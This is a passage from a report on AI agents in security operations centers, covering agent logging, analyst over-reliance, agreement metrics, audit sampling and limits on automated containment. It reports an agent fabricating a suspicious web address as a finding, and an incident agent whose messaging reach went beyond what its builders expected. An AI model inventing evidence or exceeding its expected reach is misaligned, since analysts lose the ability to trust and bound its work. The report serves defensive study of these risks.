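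A raw event is the hardest of these to dispute, but one event seldom settles a case. A query with its results is more useful, provided the analyst can see the time range and sources it covered. An agent's stated reasoning can point the analyst to the right records, but it comes from the same model that reached the verdict and may leave out what determined that verdict.

The analysts in this SOC wanted to see the source. The first version of the Companion reported its lookups as text, which was correct, but the analysts wouldn't accept it, and one insisted on repeating the lookups by hand. Banstola and colleagues then had ordinary software capture a screenshot of the page behind each lookup and attach it to the draft. The Companion's model handled only text, so it couldn't have made up an image. Analysts ran three alerts through the Companion in the four weeks before this change and 105 in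 the nine weeks after it. They kept at least some of the screenshots in 90 percent of the later reports. The screenshots may not explain the whole increase in use, because the researchers also changed the instructions during this time and the analysts gained experience.

Screenshots prove what a service returned, but not that the agent's query was sensible. In the malware case, the Companion searched VirusTotal for the program from the background reading. A screenshot of that page would have been genuine but irrelevant to the computer. In another case, the Companion named a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any lookup. Nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real finding, and the analyst discovered that it was invented only by asking where it had come from.

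### What an agent's own log must contain

To answer that kind of question months later, a SOC needs a log of its agents as well as of its computers:

| Entry | What a reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Inputs: the alert, the records retrieved and messages from other agents | what evidence the agent had |
| Versions: the model, instructions, tools and detection rule | whether a change explains a different verdict |
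| Queries: exact text, time range, time of the search, results and errors | whether the search could have found the evidence |
| Outputs: every verdict and summary, including replaced ones | what the analyst could read at the time |
| Permissions: the data and tools open to the agent | whether the agent was unable to look somewhere |
| Approvals: who accepted or changed a verdict, when, and what they had opened | whether a person really made the decision |

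It is easy to overlook which version of its instructions an agent followed. Analysts at the university could write their own instructions for the Companion, including the order of its searches and when it should give up on a lead. They handled 55 of the 108 alerts in the study with their own instructions, 38 with the original ones and 15 with a revised set. The Companion could therefore have investigated the same alert differently for two analysts, and they couldn't have told why the results differed from a log that left out the instructions. The Companion's log included the instructions, the choice of model, every tool call and the full responses.

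Outputs can disappear too. Until an analyst takes a case, Elastic reruns its agents when a new alert joins it, and replaces their earlier comment if the verdict changes or important evidence turns up. This keeps the comment current, but a team that does this should store the old versions so that a later reviewer can tell when the agents changed their verdict. An analyst can rerun the queries in Elastic's report by following their links, but the results may differ from those the agent saw.

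Most logging systems for agents have gaps in what they record. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies, 16 of them about how to record what agents do. The systems commonly recorded individual model and tool calls, with their inputs and outputs. They were less consistent in recording an agent's reasoning, its permissions and what one agent passed to another. The last gap causes the most trouble for a SOC with several agents, because evidence is often lost in those handoffs.

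Wang and colleagues also distinguish logging inside the agent's software from logging at its boundary, for example at a gateway that every tool request must pass through. Logging inside gives more context. A gateway can record requests that the agent's own software fails to log, but its records may not show which investigation they belong to. Few systems do both, though for a security team it seems worth the effort, preferably with the logs kept in an append-only store like AIDA's ledger.

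Such a log also records what the analysts do. At the university, only the researchers could read the full usage logs, and managers had no access. If a SOC uses agent logs to judge individual employees, they may stop asking the agent questions that reveal their uncertainty.

### What analysts ask for and what they keep

The largest study of analysts' everyday use of AI, by Singh and colleagues, covers chatbots that respond only when prompted. It examined 3,090 queries that 45 SOC analysts wrote over ten months. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* that 31 percent of the queries concerned the meaning of a command and 22 percent were requests to edit text. About 41 percent of the exchanges were one-off. According to Banstola and colleagues' summary of the study, analysts used the models to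 make sense of technical data but made the decisions themselves.

An agent that investigates first and then presents a verdict puts the analyst in a different position. At the university, six experienced analysts used the Companion voluntarily on 108 alerts between the end of April and the end of July 2026. The researchers compared its drafts with the reports the analysts filed:

| Part of the Companion's draft | Kept by the analyst |
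|---|---|
| At least some of the text | 98 of 108 (91%) |
| The verdict | 72 of 108 (67%) |
| The recommended action | 74 of 108 (69%) |

Analysts were willing to use the evidence without accepting the conclusion. The Companion marked 40 alerts as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 came from one rule about a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. Students on a university network often set up such connections, but the Companion had no tool it could have used to find that out.

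Nearly all the changes, however, made the Companion's verdicts or recommendations less severe. Analysts deleted a recommended action 34 times and never added or strengthened one. They made a verdict more serious only twice. Judging by the published counts, they also accepted all 38 of the Companion's benign verdicts. The alerts were mostly routine, so those verdicts may all have been right, but the study could not have shown whether one of them was a real attack. Banstola and colleagues point out that the analysts had seen the Companion's reasoning and so can't serve as independent judges of its accuracy.

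Near the end, one of the three most frequent users said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." All three thought it saved them between 30 and 50 percent of their time, based on their own estimates of how long the work used to take.

### Analysts and wrong verdicts

To measure over-reliance, someone has to give analysts verdicts that are known to be wrong. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, did this for Microsoft, which makes the agent in question. The agent sorts emails that employees have reported as possible phishing, meaning attempts to trick them into giving up passwords or money. The trial randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups:

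- A control group of 52 received the emails in random order with no AI.
- An "aware" group of 56 received them sorted, with the emails the agent called malicious first, and saw its verdicts and explanations.
- A "blind" group of 59 received the sorted emails without knowing that AI was involved.

Each analyst judged 25 real emails. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono added two mistakes to each queue by reversing its verdict on one malicious and one harmless email. For a fake Microsoft 365 message, he used the explanation the agent had written for a genuine one. The aware group knew that about 5 percent of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts and 20 percent of its "malicious" verdicts were wrong.

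| Email | Agent's verdict | Aware group correct | Control group correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious | not malicious (planted) | 54% | 83% |
| Harmless | not malicious | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless | malicious (planted) | 46% | 52% |

Analysts who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict missed the attack 46 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent in the control group. A borrowed explanation apparently convinced them. Their readiness to agree also helped them, because they wrongly flagged far fewer harmless emails.

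Bono concludes that analysts don't rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts, because the small differences on those emails weren't statistically significant. But each person had only one planted email of that kind, so the trial could have missed a fairly large effect. It's also unclear how much of the 29-point difference came from reading the verdict and how much from the sorting, which put the planted attack among emails that were nearly all harmless. The blind group's results could help separate the two, but Bono gives these accuracy figures only for the other groups.

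Microsoft's product closes emails that the agent judges harmless. Bono argues that the results support this, because analysts mostly agree with those verdicts and showing them the emails brings little benefit. His own figures suggest a larger benefit. If the agent catches 80 percent of malicious emails and analysts confirm 88 percent of those, together they catch about 70 percent. If analysts also read the remaining emails and catch 54 percent of the malicious ones the agent missed, the total rises to about 81 percent. In the trial's queue, they would have to read 25 emails instead of five. A company might decline to pay for the extra reading, but it would give up a good deal of protection.

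Having people review every alert can cause more attacks to be missed. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models analysts who recognize 90 percent of attacks and have the final say over a system's alerts. As they go from reviewing 12 percent of the alerts to reviewing all of them, the false-alarm rate falls from 0.126 to 0.007, but the detection rate also falls from 0.971 to 0.885, because the analysts wrongly close some alerts about real attacks. These figures come from a mathematical model with assumed error rates, not from observing a security operations center.

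Other experiments measure whether AI helps on average, not how people react when it is wrong. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, tested an investigation product from Dropzone AI. Over 140 people took part, according to *AI tools boost speed & accuracy for security analysts in SOCs* (Williams, 2025). Analysts with the product finished 45 to 61 percent faster and were 22 to 29 percent more accurate. The study used two scenarios, one about cloud storage and one about failed logins, so the averages reveal little about the product's rare mistakes.

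### Surveys of trust

Most figures on trust come from companies that sell security products. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a survey by Dropzone AI in which 39 percent of respondents used AI in full production and 39 percent used it for autonomous investigations. The respondents' companies never investigated 55 percent of their alerts, a problem Dropzone AI's product is meant to solve. In a survey published by Rapid7, another security vendor, 92 percent of respondents thought AI enhances analysts rather than replacing them, and 41 percent worried about over-reliance.

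The *2026 SANS SOC Survey*, which Elastic distributes, reports that 79 percent of SOCs use AI tools but only 36 percent have built them into a defined workflow. Where there is no defined workflow, analysts who use these tools presumably decide for themselves when to ask a model and how much to trust its answers, which makes the log described above hard to keep.

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with 25 SOC practitioners who had used language models. Their concern had shifted from false alarms to missed attacks, and the study recommends experiments on over-reliance. Interviews can't replace such experiments, because analysts who accept too many of a model's verdicts may believe they are checking them.

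### Why agreement isn't accuracy

Many SOCs measure an agent by how often its verdict matches the analyst's. Suppose the agent is right in a share a of cases, and analysts accept a share q of its verdicts without checking. In those cases the two always agree. In the remaining cases, assume that the analyst investigates properly and finds the right answer, so they agree only when the agent is right. If the agent is equally accurate in both groups, then

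`measured agreement = q + (1 − q) × a`

With a = 60 percent and q = 80 percent, this gives 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.92. An agent that is wrong in four cases out of ten would score 92 percent. Several other combinations give the same score:

| Verdicts accepted unchecked | True accuracy that gives 92% agreement |
|---|---|
| 0% | 92% |
| 50% | 84% |
| 80% | 60% |
| 90% | 20% |

Elastic's reported rise from 60 to 92 percent is a figure of this type. The formula shows that the measure can't rule out blind acceptance of verdicts by analysts or a lack of improvement in the agents, but it isn't evidence that either occurred at Elastic. Elastic attributes the increase to better context, which is plausible because an agent that knows how a rule usually misfires should make fewer mistakes.

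The two percentages are still hard to compare, because the analysts' behavior changed along with the agents. Elastic says its analysts had stopped reading the early summaries, so the 60 percent probably came from people who reached their own conclusions. Afterwards, they began to double-check the summary and close the case right away. Elastic also added a button, "Close Case: AI Correct", that assigns the case to the analyst, fills in the closing notes and closes it. The record is the same whether the analyst checked for five minutes or five seconds before clicking. Elastic introduced the button after the other changes, so it may not have contributed to the 92 percent. Comparing agreement in cases closed with and without the button would be a useful first test.

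Agreement with analysts can also understate an agent's accuracy. If an agent is right 95 percent of the time, an analyst working independently is right 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on only 86 percent of yes-or-no verdicts. We therefore can't conclude from the Companion's 67 percent agreement that it investigates worse than Elastic's agents. It often answered "uncertain", and its users knew things about the campus that it didn't.

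### When accepted verdicts become examples

Elastic's pattern agent learns from past cases. It reads the last 30 days of closed cases from the same rule, and under its instructions, the result the analyst picked "should be seen as the truth". This can correct the agent's mistakes. In one example from Elastic, analysts had repeatedly closed a certain kind of alert as harmless, and the agent used this to detect that it had been rating such alerts as too serious.

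It corrects wrong dismissals much less well. If an intruder runs an administrator's tool every night at 03:00, an agent with little to go on may call the first alert harmless, and a busy analyst may accept. On the second night, the agent finds an identical case that a person closed as harmless, so it makes the same call with more confidence. By the tenth night there are nine such cases, which look like nine human judgments but all rest on the agent's first guess, which nobody checked. The 30-day limit doesn't prevent this, because each acceptance adds a new example before the old one expires.

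The closing notes can have the same problem, because the pattern agent is also instructed to treat the analyst's written explanation as true. If a button fills in that explanation with the agent's own summary, the agent will later treat its own words as the analyst's. Elastic doesn't say where the button's text comes from, so this is a risk to check for rather than a known fault.

A simple remedy is to record, for each verdict, whether an analyst investigated independently, opened the evidence, or only accepted the result. The agent could then learn mainly from the first two kinds of case. It should also count repeated closures of the same activity as one precedent.

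### Blind reviews and random samples

In a blind review, a second analyst investigates the original alert without seeing the agent's verdict, its summary or the first analyst's decision. The reviewer shouldn't receive only dismissed alerts, since that would reveal the verdict. The team can mix in escalated alerts and some known attacks.

Blind reviewers also make mistakes. Bono's control group, which reviewed blind, missed about 17 percent of malicious emails and wrongly flagged 35 percent of harmless ones. So when a reviewer disagrees with the agent, a third person has to settle the case before anyone counts it as an error.

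Such reviews matter most for dismissed alerts, and a team can afford to review only some of them. A random sample at least avoids favoring the alerts that already look suspicious. Suppose a share p of the dismissed alerts are real attacks. The chance that a random sample of n contains none of them is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5 percent when n is about 3/p, which gives the rule of three: after n clean samples, one can say with 95 percent confidence that the share is below roughly

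`3 / n`

To show that fewer than 0.1 percent of dismissals are real attacks, a team needs to check a sample of about 3,000 dismissals and find no attacks. At ten minutes each, this takes 500 hours. If reviewers miss 17 percent of the attacks in the sample, as Bono's control group did, the team needs to check about 3,600.

Even this result can allow a false-negative rate far above 0.1 percent, because the 0.1 percent is a share of the dismissed alerts and the false-negative rate is a share of the attacks. In the first section's example, the system caught 45 attacks in a week and dismissed 9,760 alerts. Under a bound of 0.1 percent, nearly ten of those dismissed alerts could be attacks, which would make the false-negative rate as high as 18 percent.

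In a SOC with fewer attacks, the audit can be almost meaningless. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large SOC where only about 0.01 percent of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. An agent that dismissed every alert there would have a 74 percent chance of passing a 3,000-alert audit without a visible mistake.

Sampling is a poor way to find attacks among the events that an early filter withholds. If one in a million of those events belongs to an attack, a sample of 3,000 will contain none 99.7 percent of the time. To show that the share is below one in a million, an analyst would have to check three million events and find no attacks, which would take more than 8,000 hours at ten seconds each. Even then, at a company with 10 billion events a day, the filter could be withholding up to 10,000 attack events a day.

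A team should find more mistakes per hour if it reviews more of the dismissals that are likely to be wrong, such as those where the agent's searches returned nothing or the rule rarely fires. The team then has to weight the results before estimating an overall error rate, because the sample no longer represents all dismissals.

Some dismissals may have no analyst's verdict to compare them with. In a later post, Elastic explains how its SOC decided to let AI close 12 percent of cases on its own. For such cases, a team can no longer calculate how often the AI and analysts agree, so audits become the main way to find mistakes before an attacker's actions reveal them.

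### Planted attacks and planted verdicts

When real attacks are scarce, the team can plant harmless imitations or replay recorded attacks, then check whether an alert reaches an analyst. Because every sample is an attack, the rule of three directly gives an upper bound on the false-negative rate. The bound is about 10 percent after 30 varied attacks without a miss, and about 1 percent after 300. This takes far less work than reading millions of harmless events.

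The result applies only to attacks like the planted ones, so thirty copies of the same password-guessing attack would test the system against only one kind of attack. Inserting a finished alert into the queue tests the investigation and the decision, while performing the attack on a real machine also tests whether the logs arrive, the parser reads them and the filter passes them on.

Checking verdicts against known answers also reveals mistakes that comparing agents with one another can't. All five methods in the ALERT-BENCH test dismissed the same 26 attack alerts, so comparing only their verdicts would have shown perfect agreement on those alerts. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* reports that AIDA later escalated 23 of the 26.

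A team can also test its analysts by planting wrong verdicts. It takes a copy of a past attack, so that no live intruder benefits, attaches a false "benign" verdict with a plausible explanation, and counts how often analysts accept it. The team should tell analysts the right answer afterwards, and it has to keep these cases out of the history that its agents learn from.

The results can be used to estimate q in the agreement formula, the share of verdicts that analysts accept unchecked. In Bono's trial, the aware group accepted 46 percent of the planted "not malicious" verdicts. If those who checked did as well as the control group, which missed 17 percent, then q + (1 − q) × 0.17 = 0.46, and q is about 35 percent. In a SOC where analysts accepted 35 percent of all verdicts unchecked, a measured agreement of 92 percent would correspond to a true accuracy of about 88 percent. Bono's analysts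 were working on phishing emails for a bonus based on speed and accuracy, so other teams would have to measure their own q, and measure it again after any change that makes accepting a verdict easier.

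## Automated actions that follow a verdict

Suppose an agent investigates the accountant's 02:10 login and concludes that someone stole the password. Software could lock the account within seconds, before an analyst has read anything. This would cut off a thief's access to the files, but if the verdict is wrong and the accountant was logging in from a business trip, the lock would stop the accountant from working.

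### From verdict to action

After a verdict, the agent proposes an action, such as locking an account, and names the target. A policy check then allows or blocks the proposal. The program that locks the account needs a credential with permission to do so, ideally one that can lock ordinary accounts and nothing else. It then has to confirm that the lock worked, because a directory can accept the request while an attacker's open session keeps running. It also needs a record of the account's previous state, so that a later rollback doesn't re-enable an account that somebody had disabled for another reason.

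Orange's system, described earlier, uses ordinary code for the policy check, so the same proposal always gets the same answer. InfoQ prints an illustrative version, which applies these rules in order:

1. Reject a configuration change that the reviewer agent hasn't validated.
2. Pass the case to an analyst if the target is on a list of sensitive equipment.
3. Reject an action that could affect more customer traffic than the limit allows.
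4. Carry out an action that is within the limit, reversible and proposed with enough confidence.
5. Pass everything else to an analyst.

Containment is limited to 0.2 percent of customer traffic and requires a confidence of at least 0.9. A separate program then checks changes to the cluster itself. For example, it blocks a rule that would open the network to all sources, even if the reviewer agent approved it.

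The agent that proposes an action also estimates its own confidence and how much traffic is at risk, so an overconfident agent can pass both tests. The third rule in the printed code also differs from the written descriptions. It rejects an action whose reach is excessive, whereas CNCF's *Why cloud native belongs at the heart of agentic AI* (2026) lists excessive reach as a reason to involve an analyst. Involving an analyst seems safer, because if the attack is real, rejecting the containment leaves it running.

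Microsoft has published a timed example from its security product Defender, which can isolate a computer by cutting every network connection except those it needs itself. At the direct-selling company QNET, a user had opened a malicious file. Microsoft gives these times:

| Time | Step | Seconds since the first alert |
|---|---|---|
| 09:23:20 | Two detection engines raise alerts | 0 |
| 09:25:02 | The software chooses isolation | 102 |
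| 09:25:16 | The isolation playbook starts | 116 |
| 09:25:28 | The computer is off the network | 128 |

The decision took most of the time. The attacker may have had much longer than 128 seconds, because one part of the timeline says the user opened the file between 08:30 and 09:22. Another part gives the time as about 09:23. Microsoft saw no further malicious activity after the isolation.

People also need to know when software has taken an action. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) describes an incident from spring 2025 in which an employee entered a password on a phishing site. Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several computers. The analysts didn't realize Defender had done this, so they mistook the spreading restrictions for an attack and called in the security leadership. Defender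 now tags such incidents "Attack Disruption", which should make this mistake less likely.

### Fixed playbooks and agents that choose

Torq's *QuickAction* describes about the simplest possible SOAR playbook, a button that isolates a computer or releases it. A team can test every path through a fixed playbook before using it. But a playbook for stolen passwords will lock an account even if that account runs the nightly payroll, unless someone wrote a step for that case.

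An agent could look up what the account does, end only the suspicious session and leave the payroll running. However, a team can't test every sequence of steps an agent might choose, and a new model may choose differently. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) gives the example of an agent at Anthropic that helped with security incidents by reading logs, posting messages and drafting reports. In November 2025 the company gave it a newer model and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause, saw that no person had arrived yet, and asked another agent with access to the code to write a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went into production.

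The agent stayed within its permissions, but its permission to send messages reached further than its builders had expected. Clinton concludes that a team should limit what an agent can do rather than rely on what the current model seems capable of. His risk assessment is too generous in counting the company's own logs as trusted content, because attackers can often write text into them.

In the QNET response, Microsoft's software chose isolation and then ran a fixed playbook to carry it out, although Microsoft contrasts the software with static playbooks. This combination is probably best for most teams, because the software can choose an action to suit the case and the team has already tested each action.

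### Which actions are easy to undo

Actions differ in how many people they affect and in how completely a team can reverse them:

| Action | Who suffers if it is wrong | How to undo it | What undoing can't restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a note to a case | analysts and agents who rely on it | correct the note | decisions already based on it |
| Close a case | the organization, if the attack is real | reopen the case | time the attacker gained |
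| Block an outside address | everyone who uses a service there | remove the block | failed connections |
| Lock an account | one employee, or every program that uses the account | unlock it | lost work and failed jobs |
| Isolate a computer | its user, or everyone who depends on it | release it | lost work and interrupted services |
| Change a firewall rule | possibly the whole network | restore the saved rules | the outage, or traffic wrongly let in |

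The target can matter more than the type of action. Locking an accountant's login inconveniences one person, but locking the account that runs the backups could leave a company without backups. A firewall change could also cut off the administrator who would have to reverse it.

Some products offer a milder version of an action. Defender can disable an account in the company's directory, which stops the employee from logging in anywhere. It can also "contain" the user. According to Microsoft, the account then stays active, but protected computers restrict what it can do on them. Containment disrupts the employee's work less, but the attacker can still use the account on services that Defender doesn't protect.

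### When acting is better than waiting

Let p be the probability that the attack is real, L_a the cost of a needless action, and L_m the extra damage a real attack does while the system waits for a person. Acting immediately costs (1 − p) × L_a on average, because the action is needless only if there is no attack. Waiting costs p × L_m. Acting is cheaper when

`p × L_m > (1 − p) × L_a`

which rearranges to

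`p > L_a / (L_a + L_m)`

This assumes that the team would have taken the same action once a person had confirmed the attack. L_m is only the damage done during the wait. A team whose analysts respond in five minutes has a lower L_m, and so a higher threshold, than a team with nobody on duty at weekends.

The following costs are invented, but they show how far the threshold can move:

| | Employee's laptop | Payment server |
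|---|---|---|
| Cost of needless isolation, L_a | $200 | $300,000 |
| Extra damage from waiting, L_m | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Isolate when p exceeds | 1% | 75% |

At a probability of 60 percent, the system should isolate the laptop immediately but leave the payment server on the network while it pages someone.

The system could also block the attacker's address and leave the server running. Suppose that the block would cost $2,000 if needless and would prevent half of the $100,000 in damage. It is then worthwhile when p, the probability that the attack is real, exceeds 2,000 / 52,000, or about 4 percent. Isolating the server would prevent the other $50,000 of damage but would cost $298,000 more than the block if needless, so it is better only when p exceeds 298,000 / 348,000, or about 86 percent. Between 4 and 86 percent, the system should block the address without isolating the server.

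### When the probability is wrong

The rule requires the true probability that a verdict is right, and an agent's confidence score may not match it. A score of 0.9 is well calibrated if about 90 percent of the verdicts with that score turn out to be right. In that case, isolating the payment server saves $60,000 on average compared with waiting. If only 60 percent of those verdicts are right, isolating it costs $60,000 more on average than waiting. The decision about the laptop is the same either way, because both 60 and 90 percent are far above the 1 percent threshold.

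An average can also hide poor performance on the most important machines. Microsoft says its containment actions reach 99 percent "confidence" or higher, meaning the precision of the detectors in production. If Defender isolated 10,000 machines, 9,900 of them correctly, and 100 of the machines were payment servers, it could have wrongly isolated 40 of those servers and still had an overall precision of 99 percent. trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026) adds that Microsoft can't guarantee the rate for any one customer, whose normal activity may differ from that of other customers.

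A change to an earlier filter can make a previously accurate score wrong. Suppose a team calibrates an agent when 20 percent of the alerts it receives are real attacks. The starting odds of an attack are 1 to 4, and a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, so the evidence has multiplied the odds by 36. Then someone loosens the filter, and only 1 percent of the incoming alerts are real. The starting odds are now 1 to 99, and the same evidence raises them to only 36 to 99, a probability of about 27 percent. The agent may still report 0.9, and the system would then isolate the payment server even though the probability of an attack is far below the 75 percent threshold.

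A filter can also remove evidence that an event was harmless. If it drops maintenance records as noise, the agent may see that someone stopped security software on a payment server at night but not see the approved work order. A higher score threshold for automated action gives little protection, because the remaining evidence looks like an attack. After every change to a filter, the team has to recheck the scores against known cases, starting from the unfiltered logs.

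### Small error rates and large volumes

Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, cite a four-year study of SOCs that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01 percent came from real attacks. If software took a needless action on only 0.1 percent of harmless alerts, the result would be:

| | Quieter day | Busier day |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 24,000 | 134,000 |
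| Alerts from real attacks | 2.4 | 13.4 |
| Needless actions | 24 | 134 |

Even if the software acted on every real attack, about ten of every eleven actions would be unnecessary. To reach 99 percent precision at this attack rate, it could act on only about one in a million harmless alerts. An error rate therefore means little unless the vendor states whether it is a share of alerts or of actions.

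Each needless action also costs more when there are many of them. One isolated laptop might cost $200, but with 134 isolated laptops the help desk can't keep up, and some of their users will need each other's work. The threshold formula is applied to each action separately, so every action can meet the threshold and together they can still cause an outage.

### Should a person approve first?

The main argument against waiting for approval is speed. CrowdStrike (2026) measured breakout time, the interval between a criminal's first access to a network and the move to another machine. It averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. If a single analyst has forty alerts to handle before an approval request, and each takes ten minutes, the request would wait more than six hours. According to Microsoft, 42 percent of alerts are never investigated because of a lack of capacity.

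*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time between a break-in and the hand-off to a second criminal group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher explains that the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the break-in, so the figure describes how criminals organize their work more than how soon they do damage. Google Cloud (2026) argues that the drop makes "human-speed triage obsolete", but automated containment would also have been too slow, since the QNET response took 128 seconds. Attacks that move within half a minute have to be stopped by software that blocks a malicious program when it starts, rather than by an investigation.

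Many attacks leave more time. According to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), the fastest quarter of intrusions took 72 minutes to reach data theft, down from 285 minutes a year earlier. An analyst who answers within ten minutes could interrupt most of these. Kutscher also reports a median of 14 days between a break-in and its detection, and 122 days in espionage cases. In those cases, waiting half an hour for approval adds very little to the time the attacker has already had. Google, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks all sell automated defenses, so they have a reason to emphasize the fastest attacks.

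The argument for approval is that a person may know something the software doesn't, such as that the payment server is about to process the month's salaries. This works only if the person has time to look. Let h be the share of needless actions that a hurried approver accepts anyway. Waiting now costs p × L_m for the delay plus (1 − p) × h × L_a for the mistakes the approver lets through, so the threshold for acting immediately becomes

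`p > (1 − h) × L_a / ((1 − h) × L_a + L_m)`

In Bono's phishing trial, analysts accepted 54 percent of the wrong "malicious" verdicts. If approvers accept needless proposals at the same rate, h is 0.54 and the threshold for isolating the payment server without approval falls from 75 to 58 percent. If they accept everything, it falls to zero, because approval then adds only delay. The trial concerned emails, and someone about to shut down payments would probably be more careful. A team can measure h for its own approvers by planting needless proposals in a test system and counting how many they accept.

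Human approval makes sense for a disruptive action when a prepared person can answer quickly. It is usually better to isolate a laptop first and have a person review the case afterwards. Orange requires approval for actions on certain equipment, however confident its agents are. In the setup CNCF describes, the analyst receives the agents' full reasoning in a chat channel and can approve, dismiss or investigate the case there. This makes approval quick, which helps during an attack but also makes it easier to approve without reading the reasoning.

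### When security tools act against legitimate systems

The best-documented recent mistake involved certificates from DigiCert, a company that vouches for the identity of websites and software makers. Windows uses a list of root certificates to decide which sites and programs to trust. Underhill (2026) reports in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* that an update on 30 April 2026 caused Defender to mistake legitimate DigiCert root certificates for malware. Defender then automatically quarantined them, removing them from the list on affected computers.

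Notebookcheck identifies two certificates, both present on virtually every Windows machine. Without them, computers could no longer verify some secure connections and signed programs. Some administrators spent hours looking for the cause, and others reinstalled Windows because they believed they had a Trojan. No one has published a count of affected computers.

Microsoft corrected the detection, and Hanspal (2026), writing for DigiCert in *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware*, said that updated computers should restore the certificates automatically. The cause of the false detection is less clear. Notebookcheck ties it to a real attack on DigiCert in early April, but Hanspal calls the wrongly issued certificates of that month a separate event. iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* reports doubt about whether the malware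 Defender named exists.

Other Defender errors were less serious. York University's *Microsoft Defender False Positive Detections on PowerShell and svchost* (2025) describes a faulty November 2025 update that flagged normal activity by two standard Windows programs. Affected computers displayed repeated warnings, and some webcams may have stopped working. TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged Google search links* reports that Office 365 customers couldn't open legitimate Google search links on 2 September 2026. Microsoft fixed the problem after about seven and a half hours.

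An attacker can also provoke such actions deliberately. Enriquez (2026) tested this for the SANS Institute in *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*. According to CSO Online, Enriquez imitated an intruder working through several accounts at a simulated company with 18 users. Defender disabled all 18 accounts, including the domain administrator's, and nobody could access the domain. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper but recommends leaving the feature on and adjusting it for each organization. A real attacker would first need enough access to imitate an intrusion on several accounts, and a larger company would have more administrators to disable.

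Defender did nearly the opposite in another laboratory. Prinos and Brush, who work for the security company Horizon3.ai, ran the company's automated attack tool against eight machines protected by Defender. Defender repeatedly contained essentially one user, whose account the tool had used to get in. It didn't contain the administrator account or the many others that the tool used. The two setups differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but together the results make it hard to predict what Defender would do in a given company.

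There seems to be no public case of a SOC with several language-model agents wrongly shutting down a legitimate system. Such SOCs are new and companies rarely publish their mistakes, so the lack of a public case is only weak evidence that these SOCs are safe. The faulty Defender updates spread widely because one vendor supplies many organizations. A multi-agent SOC could have the same problem on a smaller scale if one prompt or policy controls every response.

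### Limits that work without a person

A rate cap limits how many actions the software can take in a given time. With a cap of three account locks an hour, 15 of the 18 accounts in Enriquez's test would still have worked after the first hour. When the software reaches the cap, it should page someone, because an attacker could use up the allowance with decoys before starting the real attack. The cap should also limit the combined effect of these actions. Orange's printed policy limits each containment to 0.2 percent of customer traffic but sets no limit on the total, so ten containments could affect 2 percent.

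An expiry time ends an action unless someone renews it. Defender's automatic isolation of computers works this way, and iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* notes that operators can release a computer earlier. Expiry limits the harm from a mistake nobody notices, and so lowers L_a. But it also releases computers that an attacker still controls, and Microsoft warns that releasing one too soon could let the attacker resume. A person should therefore get a reminder before the time runs out. Blocks on network addresses need an expiry too, since a network may reassign the attacker's address to someone else.

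Some actions don't expire, and some are hard to reverse. Prinos and Brush could release isolated computers with a script, but they had to release contained users by hand in Defender's web portal. Actions can also take effect late. According to trackr.live, if a laptop is offline when Defender tries to isolate it, Defender keeps trying for up to three days. Unless someone cancels the pending action, the laptop could lose its connection on Monday because of a suspicion from Friday that an analyst has since resolved.

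A list of protected assets prevents automatic actions on machines and accounts that the organization can't do without. It should include at least one emergency administrator account, which would have helped in Enriquez's test. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains how to exclude accounts, groups of computers and addresses, but advises against it because exclusions weaken the defense. An attacker who finds an excluded machine can work from it more safely. Partial blocking is a compromise between exclusion and full isolation. According to trackr.live, Defender doesn't fully isolate domain controllers, the servers that check logins, but blocks certain connections and keeps their essential functions running.

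A setting that requires approval may not cover every automated action. One of Defender's "Semi" automation levels requires approval for all remediation actions, but Microsoft explains in its configuration guide that attack disruption can still act without approval at the "Semi" level. Choosing this level therefore does not ensure that a person controls containment.

In a staged rollout, the software first only records what it would have done. The team compares these records with what happened, turns on the action for a few machines, and then expands to more. Prinos and Brush cite Microsoft guidance that recommends 30 days of recording for rules that customers configure. Microsoft says it also tests its own disruption detectors this way before releasing them widely.

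A good result in the trial period may not last. Prinos and Brush ran the same kind of attack test on 18 and 20 May without changing Defender's configuration, and the number of blocked actions rose from 111 to 991. Alerts left over from earlier tests may explain part of the increase. After the researchers began clearing these alerts between runs, the starting tests they ran later produced only 2 and 71 blocked actions. Real companies also have leftover alerts, so a team should keep comparing the number and type of automatic actions with those in the trial.

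With automatic reversal, the software checks the effect of each action and undoes it if it appears to cause harm. For example, if the software blocks an address and successful payments fall by 30 percent within five minutes, it could remove the block and page an analyst. This needs a measure that responds quickly and a saved copy of the earlier settings. However, the attack itself may have caused the fall in payments, in which case removing the block would help the attacker. For the most dangerous targets, the software could switch to a milder action instead of removing all protection.

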